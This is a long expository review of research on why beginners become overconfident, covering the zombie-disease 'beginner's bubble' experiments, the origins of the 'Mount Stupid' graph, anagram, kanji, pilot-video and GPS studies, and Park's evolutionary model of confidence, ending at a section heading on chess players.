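In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) followed people from their first attempt at a task that nobody could have practised before. Participants diagnosed invented "zombie diseases" from patients' physical symptoms. For each of 60 patients, they chose a diagnosis, stated the probability that it was right, and immediately found out whether it was. Four of the paper's six studies used tasks of this kind. The other two compared people of different ages on financial knowledge.

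The beginners did not start out overconfident, but after only a few patients their confidence rose sharply above their accuracy, a pattern Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". Confidence then levelled off while accuracy kept improving in small steps. Later, confidence began to rise again.

### Symptoms that only hint at a disease

Psychologists call this a multicue probabilistic learning task. The learner has several cues (here, the symptoms), and each is related to the right answer without settling it. Suppose two diseases, A and B, are equally common, and that 70% of patients with A have a rash but only 30% of patients with B do. A patient with a rash then has a 70% chance of having A, and no amount of practice will let a doctor do better than that from the rash alone. Suppose also that 60% of A patients and 40% of B patients have a fever, and that fever and rash are unrelated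 among patients with the same disease. The chance that a patient with both symptoms has A is then

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 78%

Even someone who has learned everything there is to learn about these symptoms should be unsure of many diagnoses.

The disease task also gives people much more information about their own performance than Kruger and Dunning's tests did. Kruger and Dunning's students estimated their scores without knowing which answers were right, whereas participants in the disease task learned the correct answer 60 times. Park (2021), in *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning*, identifies this as the crucial difference between the two designs. If participants were still overconfident at the end, being unaware of their errors can't be the whole reason.

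People may have been exaggerating or not taking the percentages seriously, so one version of the experiment paid them to report their confidence honestly, using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. In this method, the participant usually states the probability that their answer is correct, and a computer then draws a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is lower than the stated probability, the participant wins a prize for a correct answer. If it is higher, the participant gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning the same prize.

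Suppose someone has a 60% chance of being right but claims 90%. If the computer draws 75, she has to rely on her answer, with its 60% chance, when an honest statement would have got her a ticket with a 75% chance. Draws below 60 or above 90 cost her nothing. Averaged over all draws, the loss is

(stated probability − true probability)² / 2

of the prize, which comes to 4.5% in her case. Honesty is the best policy, as it is under the Brier score, but dishonesty is cheap. Someone who says 70% when the truth is 60% loses half a percent of the prize. The same pattern of overconfidence appeared in this version as in the others, which is fair evidence that people believed what they were saying. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't have done better if a good deal of money had depended on it.

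In a later review, *The psychology of being a beginner* (2022), Sanchez separates rank beginners, who know nothing about a subject yet, from experienced beginners, who know a little. She credits rank beginners with insight into their poor abilities. That insight need not be deep, since a person who knows they are guessing between two diseases can put down 50% every time and show no overconfidence, just as Ruth showed none with her constant 60%. Recognising that one is guessing is easy when the diseases are made up, but it may be much harder in a subject where people arrive with half-remembered facts and plausible hunches.

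### A theory from three patients

Sanchez and Dunning traced the bubble to "exuberant and error-filled theorizing". After a few cases, people formed theories about how to tell the diseases apart, which made them confident before they were accurate. Sanchez and Dunning attribute the pause in confidence to later patients, who challenged these theories and forced people to refine them.

Arithmetic makes this explanation plausible. A symptom that is equally common in both diseases is useless for diagnosis, but the first three patients who have it will all have the same disease a quarter of the time. If there are five such symptoms, each seen in three different patients, the chance that at least one seems to predict the disease perfectly is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. A beginner who looks for patterns will therefore usually find one, even when none exists. If she then reports 90% confidence whenever she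 sees that symptom, she will be right half the time and overconfident by 40 percentage points.

The rash in the earlier example is a real clue, but it can mislead in the same way. The first three patients with a rash will all have disease A 34% of the time (0.7³). If a learner then decides that a rash always means A, she will diagnose A every time. That is the best available rule for patients with a rash, and it will raise her accuracy to 70%. But she may be 95% confident in those diagnoses, in which case learning a real clue has made her overconfident.

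Feedback should soon disprove such theories, since the useless symptom has only a one-in-eight chance of being right for the next three patients. A learner's confidence then depends on how she responds. She could conclude that the symptoms are unreliable and lower her confidence for good, or she could add an exception to her rule ("a rash means A, unless there is also a cough") and stay as confident as before. The second rise in confidence suggests that many people did something closer to adding an exception, though the shape of a curve is only indirect evidence of how people reasoned.

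In 2020 Sanchez and Dunning reported a second explanation, based on speed. According to another draft of Park's paper, they reran two of the four versions of the experiment and also recorded how long people took. People got faster with practice, and faster decisions predicted rising confidence better than accuracy did. Psychologists call this ease of deciding "fluency". A learner who notices that they now make diagnoses quickly may take the speed as a sign that the diagnoses are accurate.

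Speed and theories could both help explain rising confidence, since having a theory may make people decide faster. Someone with a rule can check for the rash and answer while someone without one is still weighing five symptoms. People also get faster for reasons unrelated to their theories, such as knowing where the symptoms appear on the screen and which key to press. If that kind of speed also raises confidence, confidence would grow with practice even if a person learned nothing about the diseases. Separating these possibilities would take an experiment that changes people's speed without changing their theories, or the reverse.

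### Does accuracy catch up?

In popular accounts of the experiment, the gap between confidence and skill usually narrows. Hot Air's *Skeptics say do your own research. It's not that simple* (2022), a reposted essay, describes how the would-be doctors' confidence shoots up after a handful of correct diagnoses, then levels off closer to their real proficiency as they make more mistakes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes overconfidence that lasts until people's skill catches up with it.

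Sanchez and Dunning report in their abstract that learners' confidence paused while their accuracy improved, then started rising again. The pause would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, but whether the gap closes depends on which rises faster afterward.

Park examined the published figures from both papers and found that the gap between confidence and accuracy does not close. He describes three phases in which confidence rises, falls, then rises again, while the share of people answering correctly goes up throughout. (The abstract describes a levelling off in the middle phase, where he sees a fall.) The gap "eventually became positive", in his words, and grew from then on. If he is right, the popular summary fits the middle of the experiment but leaves out the end.

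It is surprising that the gap grows even though people get feedback after every answer. Suppose a learner's accuracy improves steadily from 50% on the first patient to 70% on the sixtieth. The simplest confidence level she could report is the share of answers she has got right so far. By the last patient that share would be about 60%, because it includes her early guesses, so she would be underconfident by 10 points. If she counted only the latest twenty patients, she would get about 67% and still be slightly underconfident. Any one person's tally would be off by several points through luck, but those errors would largely cancel out in a group's average. So learners who relied only on their records would tend to be underconfident. The participants must have based their confidence on something else, or added a generous amount for the progress they thought they were making.

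Another of Park's observations is harder to reconcile with Sanchez and Dunning's account. People's accuracy, and so the feedback they received, differed between versions of the experiment, but the confidence curves were "essentially indistinguishable". Confidence seemed to depend on how many patients people had seen and hardly at all on how many they had diagnosed correctly. If so, the size of the bubble depends largely on the difficulty of the task. Suppose confidence reaches 75% in both an easier and a harder version. People who get 70% right in the easier one are overconfident by 5 points, and people who get 60% right in the harder one are overconfident by 15, although both groups are equally confident. In a version where people got 85% right, there would be no bubble, and they would end up underconfident. Park identifies this as the hard–easy effect again.

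It also bears on what causes the pause. If errors force people to revise their theories, then people who make more errors should have a deeper or earlier pause, and Park's reading leaves little room for that. But comparing group averages could miss an effect of feedback. The versions may have been too similar in difficulty to produce a visible difference in confidence. Even if the average curves match, the people who did best within each version may have been more confident than those who did worst, in which case feedback did affect confidence. Park also presents the curves as evidence for his theory that human confidence evolved for learning from other people and not from one's own results, a theory that holds only if confidence doesn't respond to feedback.

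Averages can also mislead about the phases. Suppose half the learners jump from 50% confidence to 80% on their fifth patient, when they come up with a theory, and the other half do the same on their twenty-fifth. The group's average will go from 50% to 65%, stay there for twenty patients, and then climb to 80%. The average rises in two steps with a pause between them, although each learner's confidence rose only once. A fall in average confidence, which Park finds, is better evidence of phases, because the average can drop only if some people become less sure.

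Park counts six versions of the study over two papers, all by Sanchez and Dunning. A search of PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, found no direct replication by another laboratory, though PubMed does not cover every psychology journal. The early surge in confidence appeared each time, so it is unlikely to have been a fluke of one sample. No one yet knows what a different team would find with a different task, or with 600 patients instead of 60.

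In at least one other learning experiment, researchers reached a more favorable conclusion, that people's sense of confidence was accurate. In *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene (2015) presented people with sequences of two sights or two sounds and asked them to estimate how likely each was to follow the other. These probabilities changed from time to time without warning. People also rated their confidence in each estimate, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of an ideal learner who made the best possible use of the same sequence.

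The two results can both be true. Meyniel's participants were surer when the evidence was better, which is close to metacognitive sensitivity, whereas Sanchez and Dunning tested whether average confidence matched accuracy. Owen was surer of his right answers than of his wrong ones, but his average confidence was still 14 points above his accuracy. The studies also asked different questions. Meyniel's participants rated how sure they were of an estimate, while Sanchez and Dunning's gave the probability that a diagnosis was correct and found out a second later whether it was.

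### Where "Mount Stupid" comes from

Many people imagine that confidence during learning follows a curve something like the beginner's bubble. It shoots up as soon as someone knows a little, reaches a peak labelled Mount Stupid, plunges into a Valley of Despair, and then climbs slowly back as the person becomes an expert. People usually attribute this curve to Dunning and Kruger, and McIntosh and Della Sala note that online explanations of Dunning and Kruger's work use it more often than the real chart.

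The name "Mount Stupid" appears in a *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* comic strip (Weinersmith, 2020), where it labels a hump on a graph of people's willingness to give an opinion on a topic against their knowledge of it. Sentences that start with "Now, I don't know much about quantum physics, BUT" belong at the top. The syndication site GoComics carried the strip in October 2020, possibly as a rerun. The graph is a joke about who talks most, and willingness to talk may not reflect confidence. Someone who has read enough to stop lecturing others about quantum physics may be just as sure as before of what he does know.

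The version with a valley and a slope seems to come from a consultant's blog. According to *Dunning Kruger Effect* (2026), an entry on meme.com, Joseph Paris published "Lessons from Mt. Stupid" in September 2014, with a curve of confidence against wisdom whose named stages include a Slope of Enlightenment and a Plateau of Sustainability. Paris probably took some of this from the "hype cycle", which the technology consultancy Gartner has long used to chart how new inventions fare. The hype cycle has an early peak, a trough, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau, and Duncan Stephen notes the resemblance between the two curves in *The Dunning-Kruger effect in innovation*.

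Nothing like the popular Dunning-Kruger curve appears in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 paper. Its charts have only four points each. *Fake Graph* (2020) is an English teacher's account of looking for the original curve. The teacher had drawn it for years to encourage students who were losing heart halfway through a course, then noticed that some versions had a sharp peak and others a rounded one. Graph Paper Diaries' *The Real Dunning-Kruger Graph* (2017) had already shown the popular curve beside the real charts, in which the weakest students did not think they were better than the best.

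Park cites charts from the 1999 paper as agreeing with a confidence curve that rises, falls and rises again, and the chart for the logic test does dip slightly in the middle. But only 45 students took that test, so each point averages the guesses of about eleven people. One student guessing 30 points lower would move a group's average by nearly three points. Even a reliable dip would show only that slightly better students rated themselves a little lower than slightly worse ones.

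The beginner's bubble is a better match for the Mount Stupid graph, because it concerns people who are learning, and their confidence starts low and then surges. But people mostly use the graph to mock others for knowing nothing and being sure of everything, and in the disease experiments the people who knew nothing had about the right level of confidence. The graph also pairs complete ignorance with zero confidence, which makes little sense as a probability, since someone choosing between two diseases at random has a 50% chance of being right. The experiments found no valley of despair, and at most a shallow fall in the middle of an overall rise. They followed learners through only 60 invented patients, so the curve can't support any claim about what happens to doctors, gurus or people with a decade's experience. Meme.com describes a popular edit of the graph from October 2021 that puts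 "Facebook experts" on the peak and doctors far along the slope. This compares two sorts of people, who may never have been at each other's place on the curve.

### An experiment in which confidence fell first

Confidence doesn't always surge when people start learning a task. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, had 410 people in Paris and Montreal, most of them students, solve anagrams for money in a game of double or quits. The first level was training, with nine rounds of six easy anagrams, and people had to solve 36 of the 54 to pass. Those who passed could stop with €10 or go on to a harder middle level, which paid €14 for success and €4 for failure. A third level was also optional. Participants estimated their chances of passing each level three times: after a one-minute demonstration, after four rounds of training, and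 after the ninth round if they had passed and chosen to continue. These forecasts cover a whole level, so they are closer to global confidence than to confidence in a single answer.

People solved an average of 5.51 anagrams in the first round but only 4.17 in the fourth, and their estimates of their chances fell too. The average then rose to 4.37 in round five and 5.05 in round six. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues think performance recovered because being asked about their chances after round four made people notice that they were getting worse. If so, asking people how confident they are can change how they perform, which is a concern for any experiment that asks after every trial, including Sanchez and Dunning's.

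After round six, performance declined again, to an average of 3.48 anagrams in the last round, yet the people who went on to the middle level were more confident than people had been after round four. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues attribute the late decline to people no longer trying once they were nearly sure of passing. The averages support this, since they add up to just over 37 anagrams by the end of round eight, one more than people needed.

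About half the participants could not choose their path after training. They were randomly assigned either to a "wall", where the middle level was much harder than the training and the third level was no harder than the middle one, or to a "hill", where the difficulty rose more gradually at first. The table shows how confident they were of passing the middle level and how many of them passed.

| | Wall | Hill |
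|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 62% | 58% |
| Confidence after four rounds | 53% | 52% |
| Confidence after nine rounds (only those who went on) | 60% | 56% |
| Share of those who went on who passed | 31% (22 of 71) | 43% (29 of 68) |

The recovery in the third row is probably smaller than it looks. People who doubted themselves were more likely to take the money and leave, which alone would raise the average confidence of those who stayed. To correct for this, Lévy-Garboua and colleagues adjusted for each person's ability, measured by how fast they solved anagrams in the first four rounds. After the adjustment, those who went on were about as confident as they had been before they started, whether they were good or bad at anagrams. But the adjustment can't remove the whole bias, because of two people who are equally good at anagrams, the more optimistic one is more likely to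 stay.

Nine rounds of practice had therefore done little to correct people's forecasts. Those facing the wall were overconfident by 29 points, and those facing the hill by 13. Both groups were nearly equally confident, although those facing the wall had a much harder task ahead. About three quarters of the gap in overconfidence comes from the difference in how many passed. Park noticed the same pattern in the disease experiments, but it is in a way more striking here because each group knew the terms of its own path.

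The weakest third of participants made the least accurate forecasts. After four rounds they put their chances of passing the middle level at 45%, but only five of the 137 (4%) passed. That figure counts people who gave up voluntarily as failures, which is a harsh way to judge a forecast. Even among the 55 or so who attempted the level, though, only about 9% passed. The strongest third underestimated themselves on the training level, putting their chances of passing at 79% when 98% passed.

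These results contradict the beginner's bubble in one respect. Before solving any anagrams, people overrated their chances on the harder levels and underrated them on the easy one. The beginners in the disease experiments were not overconfident at the start, but their task was entirely new to them. Most people have seen an anagram, so participants probably arrived with an opinion of how good they were. Whether a beginner starts out overconfident may depend on whether she has enough relevant experience to form such an opinion, and on whether the task is as easy as she expects.

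The experiments also differ in how much there was to learn. A person can learn which symptoms matter from sixty patients, but there is less to learn from anagrams, and people's results over nine rounds depended heavily on how hard they tried. The anagram study is therefore better evidence of how people learn what they are capable of than of how confidence changes as a skill grows. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues conclude from it that people learn to be overconfident faster than they learn their true ability.

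### Financial knowledge at different ages

Sanchez and Dunning also looked for the bubble outside the laboratory. In two surveys, they compared adults' ratings of their own financial literacy with their actual knowledge across age groups. Self-ratings rose sharply among young adults, levelled off among older ones, and began to rise again in late adulthood. Actual knowledge rose more slowly and steadily. Confidence went through the same phases over 60 patients in the disease experiments.

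The likeness is suggestive, but the surveys compared different people aged 25, 45 and 70, and these groups differ in more than age. They went to school at different times, took out their first loans under different rules, and lived through different financial crises. Suppose nobody's opinion of their own financial knowledge ever changes. People born in 2000 rate themselves 4.5 out of 7, those born in 1980 and 1965 rate themselves 5.2, and those born in 1950 rate themselves 5.6. A survey in 2020 would still show a surge in confidence between the ages of 20 and 40, a plateau until 55 and a further rise by 70.

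The oldest group also overrepresents richer and better educated people, who tend to live longer and may always have thought well of their financial knowledge. Age is a poor stand-in for practice, since some people run a household budget at 19 and others first deal with a pension or a mortgage when a spouse dies. Self-rated knowledge and test scores are also in different units, so one can compare the shapes of the two curves but not say at what age people become overconfident, or by how much, without further assumptions.

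In Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, a researcher interviewed about a survey of scientific knowledge says that confidence runs furthest ahead of knowledge among people with an intermediate amount, and that the gap is absent among those who know least. Regression to the mean is an unlikely cause, since it would tend to make the lowest scorers look the most overconfident. The result therefore gives some independent support to the idea that a little knowledge makes people more confident than having none. But the survey has the same difficulty, because the people with intermediate knowledge may never have known as little as the lowest scorers.

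Surveying the same people every few years would largely settle whether the surge in confidence comes from growing older or from differences between generations. A cheaper way would be to repeat a survey and compare people born in the same years across rounds. If those born in the 1990s rated themselves far higher at 30 than at 22, while their test scores barely moved, the surge would come from growing older. It still could not be attributed to learning alone, because people's incomes, jobs and families change over the same years. The disease task avoids that problem because judging 60 patients takes too little time for anything to change except what people know about the symptoms, how fast they answer and how sure they feel.

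## What raises a beginner's confidence without raising skill?

People in the disease experiments formed theories, answered faster and learned about the symptoms all at once, so we can't tell from the results which of these made them more confident. Other experimenters have tried to change one feature of a beginner's experience at a time, comparing the confidence of beginners with and without it. An easy start, a silent video, an introductory lesson and five minutes of reading have all raised confidence, although some of these changed more than one thing.

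### An easy start

Cate, Jordan and Sanson (2026) tested the effect of the order of difficulty using kanji, characters used to write Japanese. Some kanji look like what they mean (the one for "mountain" has three peaks) and others look nothing like it. Participants learned that many kanji resemble their meanings, then guessed the translations of a series of them. Some people went from the easiest to the hardest, and others did the reverse. Afterwards they rated how well they had done and predicted how well they would manage tasks that require reading kanji, such as understanding a recipe.

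People who started with the easy characters thought they had done better and were more confident about the future. An easy start may have improved their skill slightly by teaching them how to look for a resemblance, but it can't have brought them any closer to reading a recipe.

People also rate their performance on general-knowledge tests more highly if the easy questions come first. One explanation is anchoring, in which people form an early impression and then adjust it too little. Suppose a learner gets seven of the ten easier characters right and three of the ten harder ones, for a score of 50%. If she starts with the easy ones, her estimate after ten characters is 70%, and if she then adjusts it only half as far as she should, she ends at 60%. If she starts with the hard ones, the same half adjustment takes her from 30% to 40%.

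Another explanation is that a hard start puts people in a bad mood, which makes them less confident about everything that follows. If so, they should be less sure of their answer to a question when it comes after several hard ones. *How do ordered questions bias eyewitnesses* cites experiments in which confidence in a particular answer was about the same wherever the question appeared. Order seems to change people's confidence in their overall performance (global confidence) but not in individual answers (local confidence), so the bias probably enters when they look back over the whole test.

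Another result is hard to explain by anchoring. *Question order bias in retrospective evaluations of item and associative recognition* (2016) describes two memory experiments. When people had to recognise single items they had seen before, an easy start raised their estimates of their scores, as anchoring predicts. When they had to recognise which items had appeared together, the effect reversed. An easy start therefore doesn't raise people's estimates on every task, and what holds for kanji may not hold for algebra or the violin.

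The difficulty of a whole test also affects confidence. In *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, people rated their own knowledge before and after an easy test, a hard test or neither. Their ratings rose after the easy test, fell after the hard one and did not change in the control group. The fall was much larger than the rise (a partial η² of 0.20 against 0.03, where η² measures how much of the variation an effect accounts for). People can learn something about their own knowledge from a test if they know how hard it is. But these people's knowledge had barely changed in those few minutes, so they apparently attributed too much of the result to themselves and too little to the difficulty of the questions.

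### Watching a pilot land a plane

Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022), in *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, asked online workers to imagine that they had to land a small plane because its pilot was incapacitated. About half first watched a silent, nearly four-minute video of a landing in which the pilots' backs hid what their hands were doing. A retired airline pilot who had taught other pilots called the video "100% useless" as instruction.

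Participants then rated their confidence, from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (very confident), that they could land the plane without dying and that they could land it as well as a pilot. In the first experiment, with 198 people, those who had watched the video averaged 38 on the first question, compared with 29 for those who hadn't. On the second question, the averages were 25 and 16. Both groups agreed that landing a plane takes a great deal of expertise (about 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 5), so the video hadn't made the job look simple.

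The second experiment had 582 people and varied the order of the questions. Across both orders, the video raised confidence in landing a plane without dying by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 10.0), but had no statistically significant effect on the question that asked people to compare themselves with a pilot. The increase came entirely from people who answered the "without dying" question first, whose ratings averaged 39 with the video and 29 without it. Among people who answered the pilot question first, the averages were 30 with the video and 29 without it. Jordan and colleagues suggest that comparing themselves with a pilot reminded people how much expertise they lacked before a feeling of ease could raise their confidence.

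The reported overall effect of 9.3 points combines the first experiment with only the half of the second that used the same question order. The researchers chose that half after seeing that order mattered. The preregistered analysis gives a safer estimate of 5.4 points, though that figure averages a group that the video affected with one that it didn't.

It is also hard to say how overconfident these people were. Their average ratings were well above the 10–15% chance the retired pilot gave a novice of surviving the landing, but a rating of 30 need not mean a 30% chance. The comparison between the two groups doesn't have this problem, because people were randomly assigned to see the video or not and both groups used the same scale.

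Watching also raises people's confidence in more modest skills. In six experiments with 2,225 people, reported in *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018), the more often people watched somebody else perform a skill, the more they believed they could do it themselves. Jordan and colleagues describe one comparison in which people watched an expert's dart throw at the bullseye either 20 times or once, then predicted the score of their own throw. Those who watched 20 times gave predictions about ten points higher.

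### An introductory course

A video that teaches nothing is an artificial case, since most beginners get some real instruction, which ought to make them more confident. Atir and Dunning, in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, asked whether it also makes them more confident about things they haven't been taught. They measured overclaiming, which means claiming to know something that doesn't exist. Researchers mix invented terms into a list of real ones and ask people how familiar each is. In *Semantic Context Produces Overconfidence in One's Ability to Perform Highly Specialised Skills*, Jordan (2022) describes a typical list that might include the invented "plates of parallax" among real terms such as "satellite" and "asteroid".

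Students' overclaiming about invented finance terms rose by 56% over a semester of introductory finance, compared with 8% among students in a class on another subject, according to INFORMS, which published the research (*Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do*, 2025). The finance students were also more confident that they could answer questions about the invented terms, even with money at stake. Atir and Dunning got the same result with a class on psychology and law, whose students were still overclaiming more two years later. The percentages are relative to where each class started, so a class that began by claiming almost nothing could show a 56% rise and still claim fairly little.

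The students had chosen their courses. Comparing the change in each class removes any initial difference, but students planning a career in finance may come to see themselves as finance people over those months, whatever the lectures cover. To deal with this, Atir and Dunning ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to a short training on GPS or on an unrelated topic. Those who had learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training hadn't covered, even after accounting for their test scores on it.

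Atir and Dunning give two reasons why some training can lead people to claim knowledge they don't have. People who have had some training see themselves as more expert, so they assume they know what an expert would know. They also have a rough framework that they can fit an unfamiliar term into. A student who has learned about compound interest and liquidity could easily make up a meaning for "compound liquidity", a term invented for this example, while a student who had heard of neither would be baffled.

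Part of the rise may be reasonable. After a semester of lectures, a finance term that seems vaguely familiar probably did come up, so a student has more reason than before to think she has met it. Her mistake is to treat an invented term the same way, and she may be unable to tell the two apart. The result therefore shows that students' confidence extended beyond what they had been taught, not that the course made them worse judges of what they had been taught. How far it extends may depend on the teaching. Withall (2025), in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, points out that a text presenting a complex topic as easy may leave readers badly calibrated, whereas one that stresses its complexity could make them aware that they are novices.

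### Five minutes with a list of symptoms

In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026), 86 undergraduates diagnosed invented patients with real illnesses such as measles, mumps and meningitis. They saw each patient's symptoms in three stages, and at each stage they chose among four illnesses and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%. Thirty students had no preparation, 27 studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and 29 could consult the sheet throughout. In a second experiment, the same students, in the same groups, diagnosed six new patients and could decide after each stage whether to see more symptoms.

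The table shows average overconfidence, in percentage points, over the three stages.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 16 | 19 |
| Five minutes with the sheet | 33 | 31 |
| Sheet available throughout | 6 | 12 |

Studying the sheet for five minutes raised students' confidence in both experiments but lowered their accuracy in only one. In the first experiment, these students were about nine points less accurate and about 16 points more overconfident than those who had never seen the sheet, so lower accuracy explains more than half of the extra overconfidence and higher confidence explains the other seven points or so. In the second experiment, the groups didn't differ reliably in accuracy, so most of the extra overconfidence must have come from higher confidence. Students who had studied the sheet for five minutes were also the least likely to ask for more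 symptoms.

Reading about diseases may have made students worse at diagnosing them because many illnesses start with a fever and a cough, and a student who half-remembers a list may replace a sensible everyday guess with something she has just read about. The drop in accuracy could also be chance. With fewer than 30 people in a group, a few weak students can lower the average by several points, and the second experiment is not an independent check because it used the same people in the same session. Hong and colleagues did not record how long students looked at the sheet or how much they remembered, and they registered their hypotheses only after analysing the data.

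The group that had the sheet throughout did not necessarily know more, because they were taking an open-book test, which is a poor substitute for long study. Their results show that people are less overconfident when they can look things up, but are weak evidence of what happens to someone who reads for five hours instead of five minutes.

Students were overconfident even without the sheet, unlike the beginners in the disease experiments. Everybody has had a cold and most people have an idea of what flu is like, so these students already had opinions, as the anagram solvers probably did.

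Learning more facts about a case, like reading more about the subject, can raise confidence more than accuracy. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, which Hong and colleagues took as a model for their stages, clinicians learned about one patient in stages. With each stage they grew much more confident but only slightly more accurate. In Hong and colleagues' first experiment, the overconfidence of students without a sheet rose from 12 points at the first stage to 23 at the third, though the change was not statistically significant.

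### Ease, familiarity and a sense of having covered the subject

In all these experiments, people found a task easy, recognised what they saw or had been through the material. Skilled people usually have these experiences too, so a beginner may take one as a sign of skill. Psychologists who study fluency think that people often use ease in this way without noticing. The three experiences are hard to study separately because an experiment meant to change one usually changes the others as well.

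The kanji experiments come close to isolating the effect of ease. Both groups saw the same characters, so they were equally familiar with them and had studied the same amount of material. But people who start with easy characters also get more answers right early on, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they are remembering those successes or the feeling of ease.

People who watched the pilot video had seen a cockpit, had spent longer thinking about landing a plane, and may have found the scene easier to picture. Jordan and colleagues suspected the last of these, but on average watchers found it no easier to imagine landing the plane than non-watchers did. Among watchers, those who found it easier to imagine were more confident, and this link was stronger than among non-watchers. That fits the ease explanation, but people who already believe they could land a plane would probably find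 it easier to imagine too, and it is odd that the video would work through ease without making the landing easier to imagine. The control group watched nothing, so even the few minutes' delay could matter, and a third group watching an unrelated video would have controlled for this.

Jordan's thesis, which reports 11 experiments with 3,529 people, includes a better test. People watched clips from Danish television, with or without English subtitles, and rated how well they would understand Danish in new situations, such as following directions. Those who had subtitles gave higher ratings. Both groups heard the same Danish, so familiarity with the language can't explain the difference. The subtitles let viewers follow the story, and viewers apparently credited some of that understanding to their own Danish.

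The GPS experiments rule out time and effort as causes, because the control group also had a lesson. But they don't separate the two causes that Atir and Dunning propose, because a GPS lesson both makes people feel more expert and gives them a framework for guessing. An experimenter could test the first cause alone by telling randomly chosen people that they had done very well on a GPS quiz. If they then claimed to know invented terms as often as people who had taken the lesson, feeling expert would be enough to produce the false claims. The cause is also unclear for the students with the symptom sheet, who may have been surer because the disease names had become familiar, because they had something to base a diagnosis on, or because they felt they had done their reading.

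These experiments are also limited as evidence about learners because, apart from the two courses, they lasted only minutes, and most gave people no feedback on whether they were right. They show how confidence can start too high, but they can't explain why it would stay too high over 60 patients when the right answer appears after every one.

### Park's explanation: feedback that was not worth remembering

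Park offers an evolutionary answer to that question. He starts from the observation that people learn from clear feedback. For example, someone who pays a late fee on a credit card often pays on time afterwards. People learn much less well when results are noisy, so that good decisions often turn out badly and bad ones well. Other animals seem to handle noisy results better. Park cites a review of 11 studies of foraging and reproduction in 13 species, in which all but one species behaved roughly as Bayes' rule requires. This raises the question of why humans do worse than other animals.

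Park argues that our ancestors gained little by keeping track of their own successes, because they learned to hunt or process food mainly by copying people who already could. Remembering past results also took a forager's attention away from dangers such as predators and loose rocks. Park's model represents this as a penalty each time the learner commits a result to memory. If the penalty is high enough, the best strategy is to remember none of the results and to base confidence on how much one has learned so far and how quickly.

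The rest of the model describes what the learner, whom Park calls the student, doesn't know. Each task takes a certain total amount of knowledge to master, and the student can't see how much. In one version of the model,

expected success = knowledge so far ÷ knowledge needed

so a student who has learned two units of a task that takes eight can expect a quarter of the best possible result. The student also can't be sure that the role model is any help. If the role model has really mastered the task, the student is imitating, and the task is certainly learnable. If not, the student is in effect working it out alone, which Park calls innovation, and some of those tasks are impossible. He compares the two to an exam question, which the teacher must have solved, and a research problem, which may have no solution.

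A worked example shows where the dip comes from. Suppose one task in ten is impossible because the role model is no help. Among the tasks that can be learned, half of the students who are still learning master the task with each further lesson. A student who has had n lessons without mastering it should think that

chance the task is impossible = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ)

| Lessons without mastery | Confidence if sure the role model is genuine | Chance the task is impossible | Confidence if unsure |
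|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 53% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 66% | 31% | 46% |
| 3 | 73% | 47% | 39% |
| 4 | 77% | 64% | 28% |

Here confidence is the success the student should expect at their present level of knowledge. A student who trusts the role model grows steadily more confident, because each lesson adds knowledge while the amount still to learn stays the same on average. A student with doubts gains the same knowledge, but each lesson without mastery also gives them reason to think they will never reach it. After the second lesson the doubt outweighs the knowledge, and confidence falls. Park proves more generally that, if success depends on knowledge in a plausible way, the best estimate of confidence can dip only if some students who think they are imitating are really innovating.

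A student's confidence can recover because they can check whether their role model is genuine. Imitation is usually faster than innovation, so a student can put in extra effort to time their own progress. In the example, about a third of those still learning after four lessons would find that their role model is genuine, and their confidence would rise to 77%. The others would do well to drop the task and find someone else to copy, so those who carry on are surer than before. Quick progress is a good sign in this model, which might also explain why people in the disease experiments grew surer as they got faster.

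Park's theory is that people evolved to have a confidence curve of this shape and now apply it even to invented diseases, where they have no role model to copy. This offers a single explanation for persistent overconfidence, the hard–easy effect, the dip and the near-identical confidence curves. But the model only shows that such a curve could have been the best strategy. Park chose some of its values to produce a rise, a fall and another rise, and nobody has measured how much of a burden remembering a result was for an ancestral forager. Birds also have to watch for predators, so the argument also requires copying to have been so useful to humans that their own results were hardly worth remembering.

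The most direct test of Park's model would randomly assign people to an easier or a harder version of the disease task, with a gap of perhaps 30 points in accuracy, and give both groups the same 60 patients' worth of practice. If Park is right, the two groups' confidence curves should nearly coincide. If people attend to their results at all, the curves should diverge. The anagram solvers lowered their estimates when their results got worse, which is evidence against the model, although it covers only noisy results and people can see plainly whether they have solved an anagram.

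A second experiment would change how noisy the feedback is. If each symptom always pointed to one disease, people should start to learn from their errors and become less overconfident. Most theories of learning would predict the same, so this result would only weakly support Park's account, though a failed prediction would count against it.

Experimenters could test his most distinctive prediction, which concerns the role model, by giving everyone the same written advice on diagnosing the diseases. They would tell half the participants that it came from an expert with a proven record and the other half that nobody had checked it. He predicts that confidence would dip partway through only in the second group, even though both groups saw the same patients and got the same feedback. Neither the fluency explanation nor the theory that beginners see patterns in a few cases gives an obvious reason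 to expect this difference.

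## Does long experience bring confidence into line with skill?

The disease and anagram experiments followed learners through 60 patients or nine rounds. Other researchers have studied people with months or years of practice at driving a truck, sitting exams, treating patients or playing chess. Some found that the gap between confidence and skill narrowed with experience. But truck drivers were still overconfident after two years, and so were chess players who had competed for nearly 19 years on average.

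### Chess players who know their rating

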